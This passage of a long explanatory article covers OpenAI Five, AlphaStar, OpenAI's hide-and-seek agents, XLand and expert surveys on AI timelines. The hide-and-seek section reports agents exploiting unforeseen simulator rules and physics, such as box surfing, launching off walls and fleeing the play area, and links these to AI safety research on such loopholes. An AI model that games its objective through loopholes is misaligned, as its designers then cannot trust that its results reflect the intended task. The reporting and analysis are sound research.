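| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars, at The International | 0–2 |
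| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

OpenAI reported that the program's one loss on 5 August came after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. At The International, paiN Gaming won through "high-level strategic pushes", according to OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results*. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reported that both human teams also spent time trapping the bots in situations they could not escape.

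OG prepared for such weaknesses and picked an unorthodox line-up to exploit them, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. OG still lost both games, the second in 21 minutes.

The match used a restricted version of the game. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported 17, and the rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once. The small pool gave the program an advantage in the draft, where teams take turns picking heroes. Seventeen heroes allow 4,900,896 pairs of line-ups, few enough for OpenAI to estimate the program's chance of winning with each one and search through every possible reply. The full pool allows about 2 × 10^16. In the first game, the program's estimate of its chances rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. If the estimate was accurate, OG's chances fell considerably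 before play began, in a version of the draft that professionals do not normally practise.

OpenAI's attempt to train with more heroes suggests that the restricted pool mattered. In its account of the OG match, the company said it had spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes (OpenAI, 2019). The program reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time. Berner and colleagues suggested that a larger pool would slow learning only a little, since using 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20%. The 25-hero attempt is better evidence because it measured high-level play.

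From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let the public play against the program in an event called Arena. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some right after the draft. Without those games, its record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams won those 42 games, so at least one team won more than once, which could reflect skill or a trick that works every time. Berner and colleagues don't say how the teams won. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-against-one bot. When a test player kept beating that bot, the team increased the randomisation in training, and the player began to lose. Players later found much clearer examples of repeatable wins in Go.

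### AlphaStar's start from human games

AlphaStar's team did not expect self-play to discover StarCraft II strategies from scratch. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft but uses them badly, it loses more often, so training steers it back to ground units. It would have to take thousands of correct steps by chance before aircraft helped it win.

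The team therefore first trained a network to predict the actions of human players in 971,000 recorded games. This network alone was better than 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, the agents' main reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training also penalized them for drifting too far from the network trained on human games. In some games they also received rewards for following a build order, the sequence in which a human player had produced the first 20 buildings and units.

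### A league to stop strategies going in circles

StarCraft II has strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest version may cycle through these strategies endlessly, with each new version beating the one before it but none being harder to beat overall.

AlphaStar's main agents also played frozen copies from earlier in training, and most often faced the ones they were least likely to beat. The program gave each old opponent a weight of (1 − win rate)^p. With p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

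The team also trained exploiters, agents meant only to expose weaknesses in others. A main exploiter only needed to beat the main agents. If it found an early attack they could not stop, for example, the main agents kept facing that attack until they learned to defend against it. The exploiter then went back to the human-trained weights and looked for another weakness. League exploiters looked for strategies that could beat the whole league. The league trained three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine exploiters for 44 days, using 32 TPUs per agent. It produced almost 900 frozen players.

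The team ran a smaller experiment on one map with one race to measure how much each part contributed. On the experiment's Elo scale, a bot that does nothing is rated 0, and the strongest of the game's built-in bots tested is rated 603.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
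| Plus the penalty for drifting from it | 1,400 |
| Plus rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) concludes that self-play alone was not enough for StarCraft, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. With human data but no exploiters, agents trained by pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 reached by agents that also played older versions. However, their worst win rate against their own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agents. Self-play produced a strong agent that forgot how to beat old strategies, which matters against people because they can use any of them.

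### Grandmaster, and the argument over clicks

In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar won five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who was not playing his usual race, and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The program could see everything visible to its units at once, without moving a camera as people must, and it had looser limits on how often it could act. A version that had to use a camera then lost a game to MaNa.

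These differences raise the question of whether AlphaStar won by better strategy or by controlling its units faster and more precisely than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted standard of fairness for such matches. For the 2019 version they added a camera view and a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds. The program took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it observed, and could take longer when it had chosen to wait before looking again.

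This version played anonymously on the public European server, which had about 90,000 ranked players. Its ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg put it in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players. Its percentiles imply that roughly 60 people were rated higher than it was with Protoss, 130 with Terran and 220 with Zerg. TLO, one of the professionals AlphaStar had beaten 5–0, had a rating of 6,334 from his own recent games, so AlphaStar was about as strong as he was when it played Protoss.

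AlphaStar averaged slightly more effective actions per minute than its human opponents (183 against 174 with Terran), but its peaks were much lower (a maximum of 571 against 873). In the smaller experiment, halving its action limit lowered its rating by only 4 Elo points, and removing the limit lowered it by 148. Speed was therefore probably not the source of its strength in 2019. Restricting its view to a camera mattered more. Among agents trained only on human games, one that saw the whole visible map beat a built-in bot 96% of the time, while one limited to a camera won 87%.

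Precision is harder to judge because action counts don't measure it. AlphaStar could select any group of its units at once, and it could target places more accurately than a person outside its camera view but less accurately inside it. TLO said its control was excellent but did not feel superhuman, and that it missed things when he attacked in several places. He was judging as a professional player, but he was also a member of the team and an author of the paper.

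DeepMind described the result in *AlphaStar* (2019) as the first time an AI had reached the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions". AlphaStar played on four of the seven maps then in use, the minimum number that human players must accept. The larger gap in the evidence is that opponents did not know whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues say the test did not measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

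OpenAI Five raised similar questions. In June 2018 it reacted in 80 milliseconds on average, faster than any person. The final version took 217 milliseconds, close to the typical human reaction time of 250, but it still received all its information at once.

### Was scale enough?

OpenAI Five's own developers are on record as surprised by it. In 2018 they wrote that researchers, "including ourselves", had generally believed that planning over long periods would need fundamentally new methods. One candidate was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy sets goals for another to carry out. After the OG match, OpenAI concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". Both statements describe earlier beliefs in hindsight, but the developers had little reason to claim a mistake they hadn't made.

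By April 2019 OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2. A professional who played ten hours a day for ten years would accumulate about four years. Adjusting the weights took 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. This was only about 30% of the cost, and running the games and the players made up most of the rest.

OpenAI credited the improvement between its losses in August 2018 and its wins in April 2019 to eight times more training compute, but its own later experiment suggests that scale was only part of the reason. After the OG match, the team trained a new network, called Rerun, from scratch with the final design and settings. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, perhaps 1.5 times what the August version had used, and won more than 98% of its games against the program that beat OG. That program won 99.9% of its games against the August version,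 though the August version was at a disadvantage because it had trained on older rules. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from a better design and better settings.

The claim about long-term planning has stronger support. OpenAI Five had no hierarchy and no search, and when the team resumed training with longer horizons, the agent won more games. But the shaped rewards shortened the problem by giving the program credit for useful actions within seconds. In a small test with rewards only for winning and losing, the program still beat a hand-written bot consistently, though it learned much more slowly. In StarCraft II, agents trained without human data performed worse than the easiest built-in bot, though that experiment used limited training. The two projects show that existing methods could handle thousands of steps when people supplied either useful intermediate rewards or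 examples to imitate.

These results are weaker evidence of general ability. OpenAI Five could play only Dota 2, with a pool of 17 heroes, and needed further training when the rules changed. It could, however, play alongside human teammates even though it had trained only with copies of itself. OpenAI had assumed this would need separate training.

### After the matches

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor in April 2019 but kept using its methods. The company had already used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block, training entirely in simulation. It also used PPO and self-play to train the hide-and-seek agents it announced that September, and PPO later became a common way to adjust language models to human preferences.

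Other researchers adopted AlphaStar's league. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source version that added new types of exploiter and was trained to play only one race, Zerg. Its developers could not get an official rating without Blizzard's permission, so they tested it directly against Master and Grandmaster players. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), later StarCraft work includes systems that separate overall strategy from the control of individual units, a form of the hierarchy that OpenAI Five had managed without.

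## Tool use in the hide-and-seek experiment

In September 2019 OpenAI described agents that learned to build shelters, climb ramps and ride on boxes while playing hide-and-seek in a simulated room. They learned without the shaped rewards used to train OpenAI Five or the human games that AlphaStar started from. The experiment appears in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). The agents went through six strategies, and the last two surprised the researchers.

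### The room and the reward

The game takes place in an area about 18 metres square. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps, three to nine boxes, and randomly placed walls and rooms. The agents are round and can move in any direction, turn, grab a nearby object and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The agents receive the position, velocity and size of whatever is in front of them and in plain view, along with readings from 30 distance sensors, whereas the Atari agents received pictures.

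A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward. At every later step, each hider gets +1 if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker gets the opposite. If the hiders stay out of sight throughout, each collects 144 points. If any of them is visible for 50 steps, each collects 94 − 50 = 44. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10 points.

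Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp. Moving one earns a reward only if it later conceals a hider or exposes one, which may take a hundred steps. The discount factor is 0.998, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 82% as much as an immediate one, and a hider can get credit for a box it locked during the preparation phase.

OpenAI used PPO and self-play, as it had for OpenAI Five, but with a network about one-hundredth the size (1.6 million weights). The agents shared these weights, but each acted only on its own observations and memory. The value function, used only in training, also received the position of everything the agents could not see. Without this extra information, agents trained with the same amount of computing never got past the third strategy.

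### Six strategies

| | Strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
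| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | 458 million |

All of these figures are approximate, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. In their tests of training scale, Baker and colleagues reported that the fourth strategy appeared after 132 million games, or 34 hours of training. A person who played ten games a day would need about 125,000 years to play 458 million games.

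Each strategy becomes worth learning only after the other side has changed its behaviour. While the hiders merely run, a seeker does best by chasing them, and using a ramp wastes time. Once the hiders sit in a locked shelter, chasing earns −1 at every step. A seeker that happens to use a ramp to get over the wall earns +1 instead, so training makes ramp use more likely. When enough seekers use ramps, a shelter alone no longer protects the hiders, and locking the ramps away becomes worth the time.

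A group at DeepMind had named this kind of sequence an autocurriculum six months earlier. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) define it in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* as a series of challenges that interacting learners create for one another. They saw it as a way round the "problem problem", which is having to design new environments once agents have learned all they can from the old ones. Their example is a solitaire version of Go in which one player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible, and soon learns to line the edge and has nothing more to learn. The game has occupied people for thousands of years because a second player places white stones.

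Leibo and colleagues warned that an autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies, the problem AlphaStar's league was designed to prevent. New strategies stopped appearing in hide-and-seek for a different reason. Baker and colleagues think the room probably allows no seventh strategy. Even the sixth works only partly, because one or two hiders often run out of time to lock every box, and the hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered it. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider and teams of three locked 36% more, which the researchers interpret as division of labour. The 36% gain is modest for three times as many hiders, though the number of boxes is limited.

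### Box surfing and other unintended behaviour

Baker and colleagues had believed that locking away the ramps would be the last strategy to emerge. The fifth strategy, which they call box surfing, works because an agent can apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it can therefore move with the box. A person cannot do this, because moving forward requires something outside the box to push against. "We were definitely surprised by things like that," Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine. The magazine also reports that the first four strategies had not surprised the team.

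In its launch announcement on Twitter, reproduced by The Sociable, OpenAI said the agents had used tools to "break our simulated physics". This exaggerates box surfing, in which the seekers used a movement rule that the designers had chosen without foreseeing all its consequences. OpenAI described it better in its longer post, where it said the team had not known that the environment supported some of the strategies.

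Other exploits did depend on flaws in the simulation. OpenAI described in a tweet how seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Some hiders shielded themselves with boxes and ran out of the play area, which the 10-point penalty discourages. The researchers left box surfing in the game, and the hiders found a defence against it. Baker and colleagues consider designing environments without such loopholes an open problem, and they cite earlier work on AI safety, where researchers had been collecting similar cases.

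A variant of the game shows how hard it is to steer agents by adjusting the rules. Hiders had to stop seekers from eating 50 pellets of food. The researchers expected them to build a large fort over it, but the hiders never did. They used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. This version penalised hiders that stayed too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. When the researchers removed the penalty, the hiders learned the trick in half the time. When they extended it to the whole game, learning took twice as long, and the hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers into the corner with a long box.

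### Smaller batches and simpler rooms

At each update, the program trained on a batch of 64,000 pieces of experience, each ten steps long. With batches of 32,000, the agents reached the fourth strategy in about the same number of games but took more hours. With 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach it. Baker and colleagues write that these runs "never converged", but OpenAI says only that the agents did not get there in the games allotted, so they may just have been slower. A small batch may contain too few of the rare games in which a ramp made a difference.

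The team also varied how much the room changed between games. With random walls, the agents found all six strategies even with one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shape. Without walls, teams of one to three found four strategies. With one agent on each side and no walls, the agents found only two, and the hiders typically carried boxes around as shields and built nothing.

Baker and colleagues conclude that random variation helps agents discover tools. But they tested this by removing the walls entirely, so the result could also reflect the usefulness of walls, since a hider with a wall behind it needs fewer boxes for a shelter. In a simpler room where the interior walls were fixed but the door positions varied, the agents still went through the first four strategies.

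### The transfer tests

To test whether the agents had learned skills they could use elsewhere, the team gave them five new tasks in the same simulator. The team compared them with agents trained from scratch and with agents first trained with count-based exploration, which rewards reaching unfamiliar situations. The reward is 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times the program has visited that situation, so it drops from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth.

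| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploration agent |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
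| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as training from scratch, reached slightly more slowly |

The shelter construction result most weakens a strong reading of the experiment. The hide-and-seek agents had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games, yet they had no head start over an untrained network on this task. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. Memory and navigation improved with training, and on lock and return the final agents scored 20% higher than those from the first stage.

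Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills are so entangled that further training cannot easily separate and reuse them. The test itself may also have removed some of the skill, because the team reset the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into actions, before each task. Most of the comparisons rest on three training runs, too few to draw firm conclusions from small differences.

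### What the agents' tool use amounted to

Baker and colleagues define tool use as cases in which agents "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs". The agents changed their environment and earned reward by doing so, but nothing in the experiment shows that they did it intentionally, since training strengthens whatever actions come before a reward. An agent that found a substitute when there was no ramp, for example, would be evidence of intention.

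The agents could apply their skills flexibly within the game but gained little from them in other tasks. The room was different in every game, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually when the researchers added more hiders or ramps than the agents had trained with.

The agents also had help beyond the reward. The designers chose the boxes, ramps, locks and preparation phase, and learning could become drastically slower if they changed the minimum number of long boxes or replaced team locks with individual ones. Baker and colleagues argue that competition needs less guidance than count-based exploration, which stopped producing much box movement when it counted everything an agent could observe instead of only the boxes' positions. The comparison is fair, but both methods depended on people choosing what the agents could interact with.

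Commentators went further than the evidence. Danny Lange, a vice president at the games company Unity, wondered in Quanta Magazine whether such systems would invent a ladder. The same article suggests that the agents had taught themselves to make their own tools, but the boxes and ramps were already in the room and the agents could not reshape them. An article on the World Economic Forum (2019) website suggested that agents might carry such skills into the real world "with some modification", but the transfer tests give little reason to expect this.

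Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the AI firm Nnaisense, asked whether the result was surprising after Dota and StarCraft and saw "no groundbreaking methods". He was right about the methods, which were largely OpenAI Five's. But the designers of Dota and StarCraft had built in the units and their uses, while the designers of hide-and-seek had not planned for agents to ride boxes. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient", but he told Inverse that agents in a much more complex world might solve problems people cannot yet solve.

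### From sumo wrestlers to XLand

OpenAI had tested the idea two years earlier with simulated bodies and hardly any objects. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), humanoids and four-legged "ants" competed in four contests, including sumo and penalty kicks. They learned to duck, tackle and feint without any reward for these moves. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, they needed shaped rewards for basics such as standing and walking during the first 10–15% of training. Agents that kept those rewards throughout did worse, and in sumo they learned to stand up and move to the middle of the ring.

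Bansal and colleagues found more encouraging evidence of transfer. They exposed an agent trained at sumo to simulated gusts of wind, which it had never encountered. In the weakest wind, it stayed upright for 372 steps on average, against 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. However, sumo also trains an agent to stay upright when pushed, so the two tasks were similar.

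DeepMind tried to train more general skills by using a wider range of games. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in XLand, a 3D environment whose worlds and goals a program generates. Each agent receives its goal as an input, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The program kept adjusting the tasks so that they were neither too easy nor too hard, which automated part of the design work behind the "problem problem". According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

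The researchers did not train the agents on hide-and-seek, yet the agents got better at both hiding and seeking during training, probably because many other games had taught them to keep an opponent in view. The agents earned some reward in every test task that a person could do, but this required only one rewarded step out of 900.

One task put a purple pyramid on an upper floor in a world without ramps, a situation that could not occur in training. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. The agent's estimate of future reward jumped when the slab was in place, before the agent reached the pyramid. This is better evidence than anything in the hide-and-seek experiment that an agent recognised what a tool was for, although the slab landed there by luck. DeepMind cautioned that such behaviour often looks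 accidental. The agents failed when they had to build several ramps or bridge a chasm they could not climb out of.

Transfer was also much stronger than in hide-and-seek. On a set of hand-made tasks, agents trained from scratch for 30 minutes scored at least 9% of the best possible result. The XLand agents scored at least 39% with no extra training and 77% after 30 minutes of it. This is probably because an agent that trains on millions of tasks cannot rely on habits that suit only one. But all the tests took place inside XLand, with the same controls and kinds of object.

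In DeepMind's next version, the designers could hide rules from the player. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an agent that gets several attempts at a task and keeps its memory between them, so it can experiment in one attempt and use what it finds in the next.

By 2025 Google DeepMind had brought language models into this line of work. SIMA 2, an agent for 3D game worlds announced that November, is built on the company's Gemini model and first learned from human demonstrations. The company also tested it in worlds generated on request by another system, Genie 3. Such worlds offer a new answer to the "problem problem", but much of SIMA 2's general knowledge comes from human data, whereas the hide-and-seek agents had to discover everything through competition.

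## Timelines to human-level AI: expert surveys and the compute curve

The game agents could do little outside their own simulators, but people could still see their success as a sign that AI with general human ability was closer than it had seemed. Researchers call a forecast of when such AI will arrive a timeline. If AlphaGo and its successors changed expectations about AI in general, timelines from before and after them should differ.

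The young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought, according to a history cited in Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 59% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 50 years. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered earlier failed predictions.

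### Six surveys since 2012

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported the answers in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016, reposted 2025). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 21% of them replied. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, then ran further rounds, starting with the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It published the latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026.

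The last column gives the year by which respondents as a group thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI. The dates for the AI Impacts rounds come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

| Answers collected | Survey | Respondents | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 2040 |
| May–June 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 | 2061 |
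| September 2019–March 2020 | Zhang and colleagues | 296 | 2060 |
| June–August 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | 2059 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts | 1,580 | 2042 |

The 2016 survey opened on 3 May, seven weeks after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol, yet its forecast for human-level AI is two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's. The two surveys defined human-level AI differently. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, partly because they feared that earlier respondents had pictured something less impressive. Comparing the two surveys cannot show how AlphaGo changed expectations, because the stricter question would have hidden any shortening of timelines.

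When asked which half of their career had seen faster progress in machine learning, 67% of the 2016 respondents chose the second half and 10% chose the first.

The 2019 survey is a better test because it included some of the same people as the earlier one, and most of the game results that followed AlphaGo came in the three years between the two surveys. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 people who answered the same question both times, and their combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the shift could be chance, but it is not evidence that the game results led researchers to expect human-level AI sooner.

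The answers of the newly contacted researchers support the same reading. Their question should have produced an earlier date because it set an easier target, asking only for machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. But they gave 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 survey when Zhang and colleagues reanalysed it with the same method.

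Respondents in 2019 expected 13 of 18 specific tasks sooner than respondents had in 2016, though their date for human-level AI had not changed. The forecast for a computer-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues thought this might reflect the transformer, a network design that had recently made programs much better at language. If they are right, progress in language was already changing researchers' expectations by 2019.

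According to Portfolio, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Because eight years passed in between, the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. Respondents brought it forward by only 2 years between 2016 and 2022, then by 12 between 2022 and 2023 and 5 more in 2024. AI Impacts called the fourteen months before the 2023 survey "eventful", and they included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two conferences to six publication venues in 2023, so part of the change could come from asking different people.

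### How much the question matters

Changing the wording of the question shifts experts' forecasts more than eight years of AI progress did. In 2016, some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same about every task. Because occupations consist of tasks, the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. Yet the combined forecast was 122 years for occupations and 45 for tasks. In the 2024 round, the forecasts were 2098 for occupations and 2042 for tasks. That 56-year gap is almost three times the change in the forecast for tasks since 2016.

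Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that researchers asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 40 years. Others were asked how likely it was to exist in 40 years, and their median was 30%. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019 and wrote that asking for a year made timelines 57% shorter. Their regression implies 43%, because the coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and e^(−0.57) is about 0.57, which leaves 57% of the original length.

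Survey forecasts also depend on choices the analysts make. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that someone has to fit a curve to the three points and then combine hundreds of curves, and that both steps require judgement. The choice of method made little difference to the 2016 result for human-level AI, which came out between 2056 and 2061, but it made a large difference for Atari. From the same answers, Grace and colleagues' method put the date for beating professional testers at all Atari games in early 2025, while Zhang and colleagues' method put it in late 2033.

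Timelines also differed by region. In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years to human-level AI, while those who had taken it in North America gave 74. AlphaGo may have contributed to this gap, since the match drew its largest audiences in East Asia, but no comparable survey from before the match exists to check this. The Asian respondents also expected machines to replace surgeons and shop assistants sooner, which has little to do with Go.

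### What the 2016 respondents expected of games

The 2016 survey also asked when 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Between 24 and 52 people answered for each task. The table gives the game forecasts under two wordings of the question. It also shows which milestones had been met, as judged by Levermore (2023) of the research group Rethink Priorities.

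| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 8.5 | 10% | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from a video of the screen | 5 | 70% | No |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 10 | 50% | No |
| Outperform novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 5 | 40% | No |
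| Match a novice at a random computer game within 10 minutes | 10 | 25% | No |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Yes |

Researchers did not think AlphaGo had nearly solved the problem of learning Go from a human amount of practice. Grace and colleagues' combined estimate for that task was 17.6 years. According to the survey question, AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life. Respondents were right to separate winning at Go from learning it with so few games, since even AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took 4.9 million games, about a hundred times Lee's total.

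Some of the verdicts are disputable. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster within three and a half years, but it received lists of units instead of video and was not the strongest player on the server. For Atari, Zhang and colleagues counted DeepMind's Agent57 as a success because it beat the human benchmark on 57 games, while Levermore did not. If Zhang and colleagues are right, experts predicted too late a date even for a milestone that was only months away. The 2019 respondents gave 2024 as the date for the Atari milestone, and DeepMind announced Agent57 about half a year after they answered.

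Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than always answering 50%. Multiplying all their forecast times by 1.5 would have given a score of 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have given 0.29. Shuffling the dates at random among the tasks gave 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which areas would advance first.

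Levermore concluded, however, that AI had progressed faster than forecast at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The median forecast was ten years both for writing good Python code for simple algorithms and for answering open-ended factual questions, and he judged that both had happened within six and a half. The median forecast for folding laundry was five and a half years, and that had not happened.

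Three of the six unmet game tasks restrict how much the program may practise, so the slow progress on them reflects slow learning, a long-standing weakness of deep reinforcement learning, rather than weak play. OpenAI had also stopped entering Dota 2 matches in 2019, and Levermore notes that his method undercounts tasks that are feasible but that no laboratory attempts. He marked writing a good high-school essay as not yet achieved three months after the release of ChatGPT, so his judgments on text were not generous.

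Progress in mathematics later surprised the researchers surveyed in 2016 far more than progress in any game. They estimated that AI would take 33.8 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates. Nine years after the survey, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a different contest for school pupils.

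### Two people who changed their forecasts

Surveys average the forecasts of hundreds of people without recording their reasons, but individuals sometimes publish theirs. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He relied on informal reasoning and on conversations with the foundation's technical advisers. Muehlhauser's history addressed the objection that AI researchers always promise too much. It found that the worst hype had ended by the early 1970s and that later writers had exaggerated some of that hype.

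Karnofsky published his estimate two months after the Seoul match, but the timing does not show that AlphaGo prompted it. Deep learning had been improving image and speech recognition for four years by then, and he did not use a formula that could include a Go result.

Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, was publicly sceptical of reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), he pointed out that Rainbow, one of the best Atari agents, needed 18 million frames to reach the median human score. That is about 83 hours of play, for games that people pick up in minutes. When people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he said no, and he estimated that he was right at least 70% of the time. He thought the successes had some conditions in common, such as nearly unlimited experience, self-play and a clean reward.

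He nevertheless shortened his timeline twice, in posts from 2020 and 2024. His forecasts are for AI that can match people at almost all economically valuable work.

| Chance | Irpan in 2015 | In 2020 | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

Progress in language models, rather than in games, prompted both revisions. By 2020, watching language models improve as they grew had convinced him that computing power would matter more than he had assumed, and by 2024 they had gone further than he expected. AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero all came between his 2015 and 2020 forecasts, so they may have contributed something to the earlier revision. He moved the early dates much more than the middle one, as a forecaster would after taking a fast route more seriously without being sure that it will work.

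### "AI and Compute"

Researchers already thought in 2016 that hardware mattered. AI Impacts asked them to imagine that computing had become only 5 times cheaper over the previous decade instead of 20 times. The median answer was that AI would have made half as much progress. They expected the same loss from halving the progress in algorithms, and a smaller loss, 30%, from halving the number of researchers.

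In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the post *AI and Compute*, which estimated the training compute of selected well-known systems, from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Compute had risen 300,000-fold and, on their fitted trend, had doubled every 3.4 months.

The two figures can be checked against each other. The number of doublings in a 300,000-fold rise is

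log₂(300,000) = 18.2,

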